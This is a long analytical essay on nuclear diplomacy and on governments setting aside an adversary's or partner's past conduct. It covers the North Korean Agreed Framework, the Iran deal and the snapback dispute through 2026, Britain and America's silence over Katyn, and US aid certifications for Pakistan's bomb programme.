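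Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), the arms-control analysts Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries keep to the old limits for a time, but Washington did not want to restrict itself while China was adding weapons. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported that by October, for the first time since the 1970s, there was no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiation. A few Cold War agreements remain in force, such as a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental war, but they do not limit weapons.

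Ryabkov said on 20 October that Russia saw no conditions for resuming talks with the United States on strategic stability, Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported. The Shenzhen declaration a month later promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Washington and Moscow still watch each other's missiles by satellite, as they did before 1987.

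## North Korea 1994 and Iran 2015: nuclear deals that set past conduct aside

Unlike the INF Treaty, which began with missile lists that the other side's inspectors had checked, the nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran lacked a sound baseline, because each government had probably hidden some of its earlier work. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States let North Korea postpone a full account of its plutonium until construction of two new power reactors was well advanced. In 2015, inspectors spent five months examining evidence of Iran's past weapons research and reported what they could establish, and their governing board then closed the investigation. The Iran deal also contained a snapback clause, which let a single complaining government restore UN sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto.

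### North Korea's missing plutonium

A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material under a safeguards agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, checks the declaration. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but made its first declaration only in May 1992, and inspectors soon found discrepancies in it.

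To obtain plutonium, a state runs uranium fuel through a reactor, then reprocesses it by dissolving the spent fuel and separating the plutonium from the waste. The plutonium and the waste should match, since they come from the same fuel. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that North Korea's did not match, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency invoked its right to a special inspection. North Korea refused again and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North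 Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June.

In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its one working plutonium reactor, in a way that kept inspectors from finding out whether it was the original fuel, as North Korea claimed, or a replacement for fuel already reprocessed. In June it left the IAEA. A visit by former US President Jimmy Carter that month calmed the crisis, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

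### Inspection tied to construction

North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite reactors and related plants within a month, and eventually dismantle them. The United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors (LWRs), which are less suitable for making weapons material, by a target date of 2003. It would also arrange deliveries of heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first new reactor was ready. IAEA inspectors could monitor the freeze from the start.

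The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, circulated by the IAEA (1994), let North Korea postpone accounting for its past nuclear activities. Under Article IV(3), the country would fully comply with its safeguards agreement once "a significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but before the consortium delivered the "key nuclear components". Compliance included taking any steps the IAEA considered necessary to check North Korea's 1992 declaration. According to NTI, a think tank on nuclear risks, compliance meant giving inspectors access to every nuclear facility in the country.

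Each side therefore kept something the other wanted: North Korea kept its secret, and the consortium kept the parts the new reactors needed to run. According to talking points reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994), American officials told the press that the agreement "addresses the question of the past" and "terminates" the existing nuclear programme. The agreement itself only froze the plants and left dismantling until much later. The UN Security Council had repeatedly called for full compliance, but in November it noted the agreement "with satisfaction".

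The clause tied inspection to a stage of construction instead of a date, so any delay in building the reactors also delayed the inspections. It also did not specify when inspectors could begin the preparatory work. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration. Under a schedule that North Korea received in April 2002, the first key nuclear parts were to arrive in mid-2005. To finish by then, inspectors would have had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002, but North Korea would not discuss a programme of work. Seventeen rounds of technical talks had settled none of the main issues. The two sides were therefore heading for a dispute about North Korea's past conduct even before the accusation about uranium.

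### What the freeze achieved

For eight years the IAEA kept inspectors at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. The freeze covered a small 5-megawatt reactor, a reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and two unfinished reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts. The small reactor could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. If output rises in proportion to power, the two larger ones together could have made 50 times as much. North Korea never completed either of them, so this benefit of the freeze outlasted the agreement. The fuel unloaded from the small reactor in 1994, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, also stayed in storage under seal.

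Nobody outside North Korea learned how much plutonium it had separated before the inspections began. American intelligence agencies thought it might be enough for one or two bombs. Inspectors also had little chance of finding new nuclear work elsewhere. Monitoring the freeze was only part of what the safeguards agreement required, and a state can make a bomb with enriched uranium instead of plutonium, enriching it in an ordinary-looking building far from any reactor.

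Waiting also put the evidence at risk. The early technical talks after 1994 dealt mostly with preserving the information inspectors would need once North Korea let them investigate. In its fact sheet, the IAEA concluded that it had never had "the complete picture" of North Korea's nuclear activities.

### Two explanations of the collapse

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, that their country had a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied making the admission. The IAEA asked it for information twice in November and offered to send a team, but received no reply.

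The agreement collapsed in about two months. The reactor consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), decided in November to stop the oil deliveries. North Korea responded on 12 December by announcing it would end the freeze. Ten days later it began to cut the IAEA's seals and disable its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. It then restarted its plants, extracted plutonium from the stored fuel, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

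Many American officials blamed North Korean cheating. The Congressional Research Service (2002) describes the reported admission as confirming intelligence that had built up since 1998, and recalls earlier American warnings that secret nuclear work would end US obligations under the deal. The Agreed Framework does not mention uranium enrichment, but in it North Korea promised to take steps to implement its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries gave up enrichment plants. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant. That leaves little doubt that it had pursued the technology, but how far it had got by 2002 is less certain, and American intelligence officials became less confident on that point in 2007.

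In its history of the project, KEDO also blames North Korea for failing to take the steps required for the reactors. That judgement is not independent, because the United States, Japan and South Korea founded the consortium and sat on its board.

Others say both sides failed to deliver. The agreement had set 2003 as the target for finishing the reactors, but workers did not pour the concrete for the first one until August 2002. Jun's *Obstacles to the KEDO LWR Project* describes a consortium that had to start from scratch in a hostile country and completed its financing only in early 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* found that Congress, which had to approve about $30 million a year for the oil and the consortium's running costs, was "highly skeptical" of the deal. South Korea and Japan were expected to pay most of the $5–6 billion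 for the reactors, so a quarrel between the two Koreas could stop the work. North Korea therefore caused some of the delay itself by refusing to talk to Seoul.

Washington was also late with its political promises. It had agreed to reduce barriers to trade within three months, but most of the sanctions it eventually eased stayed in place until 2000. The two governments never opened the liaison offices they had promised each other. President Clinton had assured North Korea's leader in a letter that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the interim energy (Clinton 1994, *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*). That commitment depended heavily on who was president, and a paper from Brookings (2012) describes the Bush administration as moving away from the agreement. According to the same paper, KEDO kept construction going at a minimum after the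 accusation as a form of pressure, a policy it called an "invisible slowdown".

The two explanations are compatible. President Bush's hostility cannot explain why the enrichment programme began, because the first American intelligence about it dates from the Clinton years. The slow progress on the reactors might explain it, if North Korea was insuring itself against an American failure to deliver them. But North Korea might also have planned to cheat from the beginning, and there is no public record of its leaders' discussions that would show its motives.

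Washington and its partners stopped the oil shipments to penalise North Korea for a suspected uranium programme, but North Korea's retaliation left it free to use the plutonium that inspectors had been guarding. The uranium programme had probably not yet produced material for a bomb, whereas the plutonium was already in the stored fuel. Keeping the freeze in place while demanding access to the suspected enrichment sites might have looked like a reward for cheating, but it would have kept the plutonium, the more immediate danger, under watch.

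The decision to postpone inspection still looks defensible. The United States accepted uncertainty about one or two bombs to stop a programme that could have produced dozens. Its mistake was to make North Korea's duty to account for its past nuclear work depend on a construction project that many people could delay. KEDO suspended the work in December 2003, when the first reactor's containment building was still incomplete, and ended the project in 2006. North Korea had received no key nuclear components, so the clause never required it to give a full account of its past.

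### Iran's file on past weapons work

Unlike North Korea's, Iran's suspected breach concerned research as well as material. In November 2011 the IAEA listed 12 areas of concern about work relevant to a nuclear explosive and judged the information credible overall, as its director general, Yukiya Amano, recalled in his *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors*. Iran denied having had a weapons programme.

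On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The same day it signed a separate "Road-map" with the IAEA for answering questions about the past, according to the IAEA's *August 2015 Board Report* (2015).

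The process took five months. Iran supplied written explanations and documents, the agency asked about ambiguities in them, and experts from both sides met. Inspectors also visited several locations, including the military site at Parchin, where they suspected that Iran had tested explosives. Iranian staff took the samples there, under procedures agreed with the agency. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) confirmed that Iran had carried out every step on time.

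But Iran only had to complete the steps. Sanctions relief did not depend on whether its answers satisfied the inspectors. In July, before they knew what the assessment would contain, the six powers promised in paragraph 14 of the nuclear deal to submit a resolution to the IAEA's board with a view to closing the issue.

Amano issued it on 2 December. The agency's main findings were as follows:

- Before the end of 2003, Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive, according to a later restatement by the IAEA (2018).
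- Some activities continued after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort.
- The work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills, in the wording reproduced in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*.
- The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.
- It had found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with the suspected weapons work, the IAEA added in a press release.

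The board adopted its resolution on the assessment in mid-December (World Nuclear News, *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*, 2015) and ended its consideration of the matter. Sanctions relief began a month later.

The assessment contradicted years of Iranian denials, but Iran did not have to admit anything or hand over the records of the work. The six powers accepted this in exchange for limits on the enriched uranium that Iran held in 2015. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. Iran agreed not to go above 3.67% and sent most of its stock abroad. As in North Korea, the negotiators put material that could soon become a bomb ahead of research from more than a decade earlier. But they asked less of Iran in one respect, because North Korea still owed an answer under the Agreed Framework, while Iran had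 given its answers and could say that the matter was over.

### The archive and the undeclared sites

Iran's old weapons programme became an issue again in 2018. In January, Israeli agents took a large collection of documents about it from a warehouse in Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented parts of the collection on television on 30 April and said that Iran had planned to build five warheads and had kept the records for future use. Iran called the documents forgeries. The IAEA responded on 1 May by restating its 2015 findings.

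Like those findings, the documents dated the organised programme to the years before the end of 2003. But a plan for a set number of warheads seems more ambitious than scientific studies. The archive's existence also showed how little Iran had disclosed through the Road-map. Analysts had to allow for Israel's interest in ending the nuclear deal, which it had opposed from the start, and for its control over which documents the public saw.

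Inspectors could test some of the claims because nuclear material leaves traces. In 2019 they took samples at a warehouse that Netanyahu had also identified, in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and found uranium particles that Iran had not accounted for. In 2020 Iran delayed access to two other sites for months, and inspectors found uranium particles there too.

After the board ended its discussion of suspected weapons work, the agency still had the right to ask about these traces, because Iran's safeguards agreement required it to declare all its nuclear material, however old. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work there had used undeclared material. That finding undercut the agency's 2015 reassurance about nuclear material. On 12 June the board found Iran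 in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the following day, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later.

The 2015 decision to set Iran's past conduct aside secured about three and a half years in which Iran kept to the main nuclear limits. The decision did not cause the deal's collapse, because Iran was still observing those limits when the United States left. But without records of the earlier programme, inspectors could not account for all of its equipment and uranium. This gave the deal's opponents a strong argument that it rested on a false declaration.

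### How snapback works

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can normally veto sanctions. In 2015 Western governments feared that if Iran broke the nuclear deal after sanctions ended, Russia or China would veto their return. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal that July, avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted if a party to the deal reported a serious breach. A veto would then restore the sanctions.

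| Step | Rule in Resolution 2231 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" | Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August |
| Draft resolution | If no member proposes a resolution to continue sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president must do so | South Korea, as president, submitted a draft |
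| Vote | The Council votes within 30 days of the complaint | On 19 September, 4 members voted for continued relief and 9 against, with 2 abstentions |
| Result | If the Council adopts no such resolution, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day | Sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time |

If 14 of the UN Security Council's 15 members want sanctions relief to continue but Britain does not, Britain can veto the resolution to continue it, and the sanctions return. Under the usual procedure, Russia could have kept them off with a single veto.

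A complaint was also supposed to go through the deal's own procedure. A joint commission of the parties had 15 days to resolve it, foreign ministers had another 15, and the commission then had five days to consider the opinion of an advisory board. With the 30 days at the Council, a government could have sanctions restored 65 days after complaining, unless the parties agreed to take longer.

In the North Korean deal, the consortium withheld the key parts until North Korea complied. Iran, by contrast, received its benefits early, and the snapback clause let the other parties take them back. That power was useful only while they were prepared to lose the deal. Snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once, however small the breach, and Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. The power to use snapback would expire with Resolution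 2231 on 18 October 2025.

### From the American exit to the European complaint

President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Foreign companies that feared losing access to the US market stayed away from Iran, so Iran lost much of the trade it had expected from the agreement. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another.

The Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that a country that had left the deal could no longer use its clauses, and the president took no action. The drafters had ensured that a veto could not block snapback, but they had not prevented a dispute over who was entitled to start it.

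Britain, France and Germany began a complaint under the deal's procedure in January 2020 but did not take it to the UN Security Council for more than five years because they hoped to keep negotiations going. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, according to *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. This work gave Iran considerable technical experience that sanctions could not remove.

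Because the end date was approaching, the three governments gave notice in August 2025. They offered to postpone snapback for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran and the IAEA announced an arrangement for renewed inspections in September, but the Europeans did not think it was enough. After sanctions returned, Tehran declared the arrangement void, as reported in Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*.

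The inspectors lost a promise of access because of the penalty, though perhaps not much actual access, since Iran was already keeping them out of the bombed sites. If the Europeans had waited beyond October, they would have had no penalty left to threaten at the UN.

### The Russian and Chinese objections

Russia and China deny that snapback ever took place, arguing in part that the complaining governments had forfeited the right to use it. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* summarises a Council meeting in March 2026 at which the Russian representative said that the United States and the three European countries had lost this right through their own "chronic violations" of the deal. China's representative blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis.

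This objection is stronger against Washington than against the Europeans, who never left the deal. The resolution allowed any participant to complain and did not require it to have met all its own commitments. However, the Europeans had not delivered the economic benefits that Iran expected, and in 2023 they kept some sanctions that they had been due to lift. Russia and China can cite the general legal principle that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement it has disowned, but the European governments still claimed to belong to the deal, which put them in a much stronger position than Washington had been in 2020.

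The other main argument is that if snapback was invalid, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the old sanctions ended permanently. An Iranian report, Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, quotes the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, calling the revived sanctions committee "illegitimate" for this reason.

No court has decided between the two positions. Most Council members act as though the sanctions are in force, but the system still does not work, because snapback restored the prohibitions without protecting the bodies that monitor them. The Council still had to agree on a chair for the sanctions committee, and never did. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that was to investigate violations. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a US proposal, supported by 11 members, to extend the panel's mandate for a year,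 according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain's ambassador compared this with Russia's March 2024 veto of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

The restored measures freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise its missile development, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Britain maintains that they bind every UN member. Russia and China, two of the countries whose cooperation would matter most, do not accept that the measures bind anyone.

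### Inspectors' access in December 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran for their safety in June 2025. They later returned, and by January 2026 they had visited all 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not damaged. Iran still kept them out of the three main bombed sites, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor as director general, told Reuters that month that he was showing "diplomatic prudence" by not yet declaring Iran in non-compliance. He thought spring would be a reasonable time to resolve the matter.

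War resumed on 28 February. By October, Grossi had told the Security Council that his inspectors could still enter only the Bushehr power station, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. His patience did not cause the war, but it also failed to secure the access he wanted.

A settlement briefly looked possible in June. The American and Iranian presidents signed an interim memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium with IAEA supervision. Grossi said of the inspections, "This is going to happen," according to The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. Iran's foreign ministry had said the day before that it had scheduled no visits to the bombed sites.

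On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. The Council could not agree on whether its sanctions on Iran were in force.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran again at the IAEA board on 19 November and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). An IAEA report of 13 November had suggested a gradual return in technical steps, but there was no agreed timetable. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of sites under attack while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot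 demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Talks with Washington had also stalled. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, reported nothing new that day (Yeni Şafak, *Araghchi*).

Iran says that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. The claim is convenient for a government with something to hide, but the danger is real, because the United States has threatened further strikes and could target any uranium that inspectors locate. Saddam Hussein faced a similar danger from inspectors in the 1990s. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial of 2 December, argues instead that openness would be Iran's best protection. That would be true only if Iran could trust the United States and Israel to hold back once they knew where everything was.

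One of the missing sites is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the visit was cancelled when the bombing started. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kilograms, also dates from 13 June. If enriched further, that much uranium would be enough for about ten bombs.

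## Partners spared scrutiny because of a common threat

The deals with North Korea and Iran set aside part of an adversary's past in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. Governments have also overlooked a partner's conduct because they needed its help against another danger. In 1943 Britain and the United States kept quiet about evidence that their Soviet ally had murdered thousands of Polish prisoners. In the 1980s the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan, which was building a nuclear bomb, because Pakistan was helping to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan. American negotiators kept human rights out of the US-China climate talks of 2021, but Congress still passed a law against goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang, and the talks continued.

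### Katyn: what London and Washington knew

In the spring of 1940, while the Soviet Union was still cooperating with Nazi Germany, Stalin's secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers, and buried some of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. Stalin became Britain's ally when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. German troops captured Smolensk the next month. In April 1943 German radio announced that the graves had been found and blamed the Soviet Union for the killings. The Polish government in exile, based in London, asked the Red Cross to investigate.

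Stalin accused the Poles of helping Hitler and prepared to break off relations with them. His ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, took a letter from Stalin to Churchill's country house on the evening of 23 April. Maisky told Moscow that the letter worried Churchill so much that he immediately telephoned his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden (Maisky, 1943, *Maisky telegram to USSR*).

Churchill quickly decided to keep the alliance out of the dispute. On 28 April he told President Roosevelt that Britain had persuaded the Poles to move the argument "from the dead to the living" by no longer pressing for an inquiry and instead asking Stalin to let the families of Polish soldiers leave the Soviet Union. Churchill also promised Stalin that his cabinet would discipline the Polish newspapers printed in Britain. The same day he wrote to Eden that there was "no use prowling morbidly" round three-year-old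 graves, a note quoted in *Germans find bodies at Katyn*.

The fullest British analysis of the evidence came a month later from Owen O'Malley, the ambassador to the Polish government in exile. All the physical evidence had passed through German hands, so O'Malley's despatch of 24 May relied heavily on facts that the Germans could not have faked. The prisoners' letters to their families had stopped in the spring of 1940, more than a year before German troops reached Smolensk. Polish officials had repeatedly asked Moscow about the missing men and had never received a useful answer. Moscow first claimed to have released the officers, then suggested that the bodies came from an archaeological dig, and finally said that the Germans had captured the men and shot them. Somebody had also planted young conifers over the graves, and O'Malley pointed out that a botanist could tell whether the trees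 had been moved there in 1940 or after the Germans arrived. He thought that most British officials who had seen the evidence were "more than half convinced" of Soviet guilt.

The US government had its own evidence. In May 1943 the Germans took two American prisoners of war, Captain Donald Stewart and Lieutenant Colonel John Van Vliet, to see the graves at Katyn. According to the Hoover Institution, both men sent coded messages to US military intelligence confirming that the Soviets were responsible. When somebody offered American intelligence officers information about Katyn that month, they replied in a telegram, quoted by the Deccan Herald, that they were interested "only if report shows German complicity".

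### What O'Malley advised

In the best-known passage of his despatch, which the International Churchill Society (2012) quotes, O'Malley wrote that Britain had used "the good name of England" to cover up a massacre, as the murderers had used the conifers. In the same sentence, he added that because Allied unity mattered so much and the Russians were resisting Germany so heroically, few people would think that any other course would have been wise or right. Without this second half, the passage reads like a demand to publish the truth.

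He therefore advised the government to stay silent in public but remain honest in private. He feared that officials who kept misleading the world would lose the ability to judge Soviet conduct. They would soon need that judgement for other decisions, such as what to do about the Poles whom Stalin had deported and still held. Churchill sent the despatch to Roosevelt and recommended that he read it, but asked him to return it.

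O'Malley's fear was reasonable. After the Red Army recaptured Smolensk, Soviet officials held their own inquiry, which blamed the Germans, and invited foreign journalists to inspect the graves. The American ambassador's daughter and an embassy secretary went with them. The ambassador forwarded their accounts in *U.S. Embassy Moscow Despatch No. 207* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1944). Both accounts criticised the Soviet presentation but concluded that the Germans had probably committed the murders. The American government now held two contradictory sets of reports by American witnesses and made no public attempt to find out which was right.

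### Whether the alliance needed the silence

In April 1943 the Red Army was fighting most of the German army, and the Western Allies would not land in France for another 14 months. Churchill called the affair the greatest triumph yet of Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, and an accusation from London would have added to it. An accusation would probably not have made Stalin stop fighting, since Germany was trying to destroy his country and he needed Western supplies. But British and American leaders could not be sure of that, and if they were wrong, they could have lost the war.

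That is a good argument for not accusing Stalin in 1943, but a weaker one for how the two governments treated the Poles. Britain suppressed the Poles' scrutiny as well as postponing its own, pressing them to drop their request for an inquiry and restraining their newspapers. Roosevelt wrote to Stalin that he expected Churchill to persuade the Poles to act with "more common sense", according to The National Interest's *The Katyn Massacre Cover-Up*. None of this protected the Poles' relations with Moscow, which Stalin had already broken off. Churchill told Roosevelt in April 1943 that Britain could not recognise a rival Polish government set up on Russian soil, but in July 1945 both countries recognised a government in Warsaw built around Stalin's Polish allies.

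Allen Paul, who has written a history of the Katyn massacre, told The Moscow Times (2012) that the West's refusal to listen was "a crushing blow" that made the Poles' fate worse. This is hard to establish, because the Red Army would have occupied Poland whatever London and Washington had said about Katyn. Paul also argues that the cover-up delayed American understanding of Stalin's rule, which is close to the danger O'Malley described.

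Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the wartime reason for silence about the massacre, but the silence continued. Van Vliet wrote a report within days of the surrender and then a longer one, which has never been found. At Nuremberg, Soviet prosecutors charged German leaders with the massacre, but the judges left it out of their verdict. In 1951 the US House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate. According to its interim report, held in the government collection govinfo, the committee had to identify the culprit and explain why Americans had never learned the truth.

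In 1952, nine years after the prisoners' coded messages, the committee made the first official American finding that the Soviet Union was guilty. *Newly declassified memos show US hushed up 1940 Soviet mass murder* (The Times of Israel, 2012) reports that the committee recommended bringing charges before an international tribunal, but nobody acted on this and the White House avoided the subject for decades. Officials were still protecting some of the evidence while the committee worked. *New Katyń Documents Declassified in 2013 and 2014* (National Archives, 2014) describes 1952 memos advising which parts of an American officer's wartime papers should remain secret. *The Most Damning Evidence of a U.S. Coverup of Soviet War Crimes* (Hudson, 2012) reports that as late as 1992, the State Department said it had "lacked irrefutable evidence" in the early 1950s.

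Moscow blamed the Nazis until 1990, when it admitted that Stalin had ordered the killings (Fox News' *Report by US witness to exhumation of Poles killed on Stalin's orders*). The admission came 47 years after the German announcement, and the war with Germany explains only the first two years of that delay. The families of the dead suffered most from it. Those in Poland lived for decades under a government that repeated the Soviet account.

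### How US law tied aid to Pakistan's nuclear restraint

Unlike Churchill and Roosevelt, who had no legal duty to judge Soviet conduct, American presidents in the 1980s were required by law to judge Pakistan's. In 1976 Congress passed the Symington Amendment, which barred aid to countries that acquired uranium enrichment technology outside international safeguards. President Carter used it to suspend aid to Pakistan in 1979, after his government discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan rebels.

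In December 1981, Congress let the president waive the Symington ban for Pakistan if he judged aid to be in the national interest. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, states openly that Soviet forces occupying Afghanistan "pose a security threat to Pakistan". The waiver power was due to expire in September 1987, but Congress repeatedly extended it. The first aid programme under the exception was worth $3.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan*. A second, for 1988 to 1993, was worth another $4 billion, half of it for military purchases (MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988)).

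With the ban waived, President Reagan relied on private warnings. In 1982 he told Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, which nuclear activities would end American aid, and in 1984 his government put the list in writing. The list barred Pakistan from assembling or testing a nuclear device, passing on the technology, violating international safeguards, or separating plutonium outside them. Reagan later added a limit of 5% on uranium enrichment, far below the level needed for a bomb, and Zia promised to observe it.

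Some senators wanted a stricter test in the law itself. An early draft by Alan Cranston and John Glenn would have required the president to certify that Pakistan neither had a bomb nor was developing one. Reagan could not honestly have signed that. The version that Congress passed in 1985, known as the Pressler Amendment after Senator Larry Pressler, asked for less. Each year the president had to certify that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Without the certification, all aid would stop. (Congress narrowed the ban to military aid in 1996.)

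The Pressler Amendment kept aid flowing to Pakistan, although it later became known there as a punishment. In a passage from his memoir published by Penguin India, Pressler explains that Congress would not have accepted another waiver without some penalty attached. In his 1991 Christian Science Monitor article, *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program*, he recalled that 120,000 Soviet troops were on Pakistan's border when senators were debating whether to end aid.

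Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler*, a Pakistani account, points out that one of the two certifications was factual and the other a matter of judgement. The judgement constrained the president very little, because anyone who favoured aid could argue, as Reagan did, that a well-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb. The factual certification depended on the word "possess". Even if Pakistan enriched uranium to weapons grade and made the other parts of a bomb, a lawyer could still say that it did not possess one until it assembled them.

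### Why presidents kept certifying

By June 1986 Kenneth Adelman, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that even this test was becoming hard to pass. His secret memo, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), reported that Zia had broken the 5% promise and had lied when American officials showed him the evidence. Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb. Adelman also reminded the White House that the administration's own definition of possession included having all the parts of a device and being able to assemble them quickly. He could not see what basis his agency would have for a convincing certification.

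The table sets the evidence beside what the president did.

| Date | Evidence or event | The president's decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 1986 | Adelman reports that Pakistan has enough uranium for a bomb | |
| October 1986 | Intelligence reports describe "dramatic progress" toward a weapon | Reagan certifies |
| July 1987 | US authorities arrest a Pakistani buyer of nuclear materials | |
| 17 December 1987 | A jury convicts the buyer | Reagan certifies |
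| 15 January 1988 | | Reagan waives the penalty for illegal buying |
| February 1989 | The last Soviet troops leave Afghanistan | |
| 5 October 1989 | | President Bush certifies |
| 28 March 1990 | | Bush waives the Symington ban for another year |
| October 1990 | | Bush does not certify, and aid stops |

The phrase about dramatic progress comes from a press clipping in CIA files, The Black Vault's *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*.

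The 1987 arrest of Arshed Pervez tested a second law, the Solarz Amendment of 1985, which required Washington to cut off aid to any government that illegally tried to buy American materials for a nuclear weapon. Pervez had tried to buy beryllium, which is used in bombs, and a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. Adelman wanted to apply the law. The State Department resisted because it feared that a quarrel with Pakistan would weaken Reagan's position in the talks with Moscow over Afghanistan, which were at a critical stage. The documents are in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

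The officials in this dispute largely agreed on the facts. The State Department's own intelligence chief, Morton Abramowitz, wrote that the buying network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". Another senior State Department official, Michael Armacost, told Zia in August 1987 that Washington had information that the Kahuta plant had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed and said the Americans would have to accept his word. Pakistan had already refused inspections, saying they would violate its sovereignty. The jury convicted Pervez on the day Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a bomb. A month later Reagan formally accepted that the Solarz Amendment applied, but waived it under a clause allowing exceptions for "common defense and security".

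The desire to protect the partnership may also have affected law enforcement. One of Pervez's associates left the United States just before he could be arrested, and some journalists have alleged that State Department officials warned the Pakistanis. Armacost did tell Zia that U.S. officials had alerted his government to an urgent problem, but it is not clear what the alerts contained. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes an arms control official's suspicion that the State Department might have influenced the outcome of an earlier smuggling trial to avoid upsetting Pakistan. The department's lawyers denied intervening.

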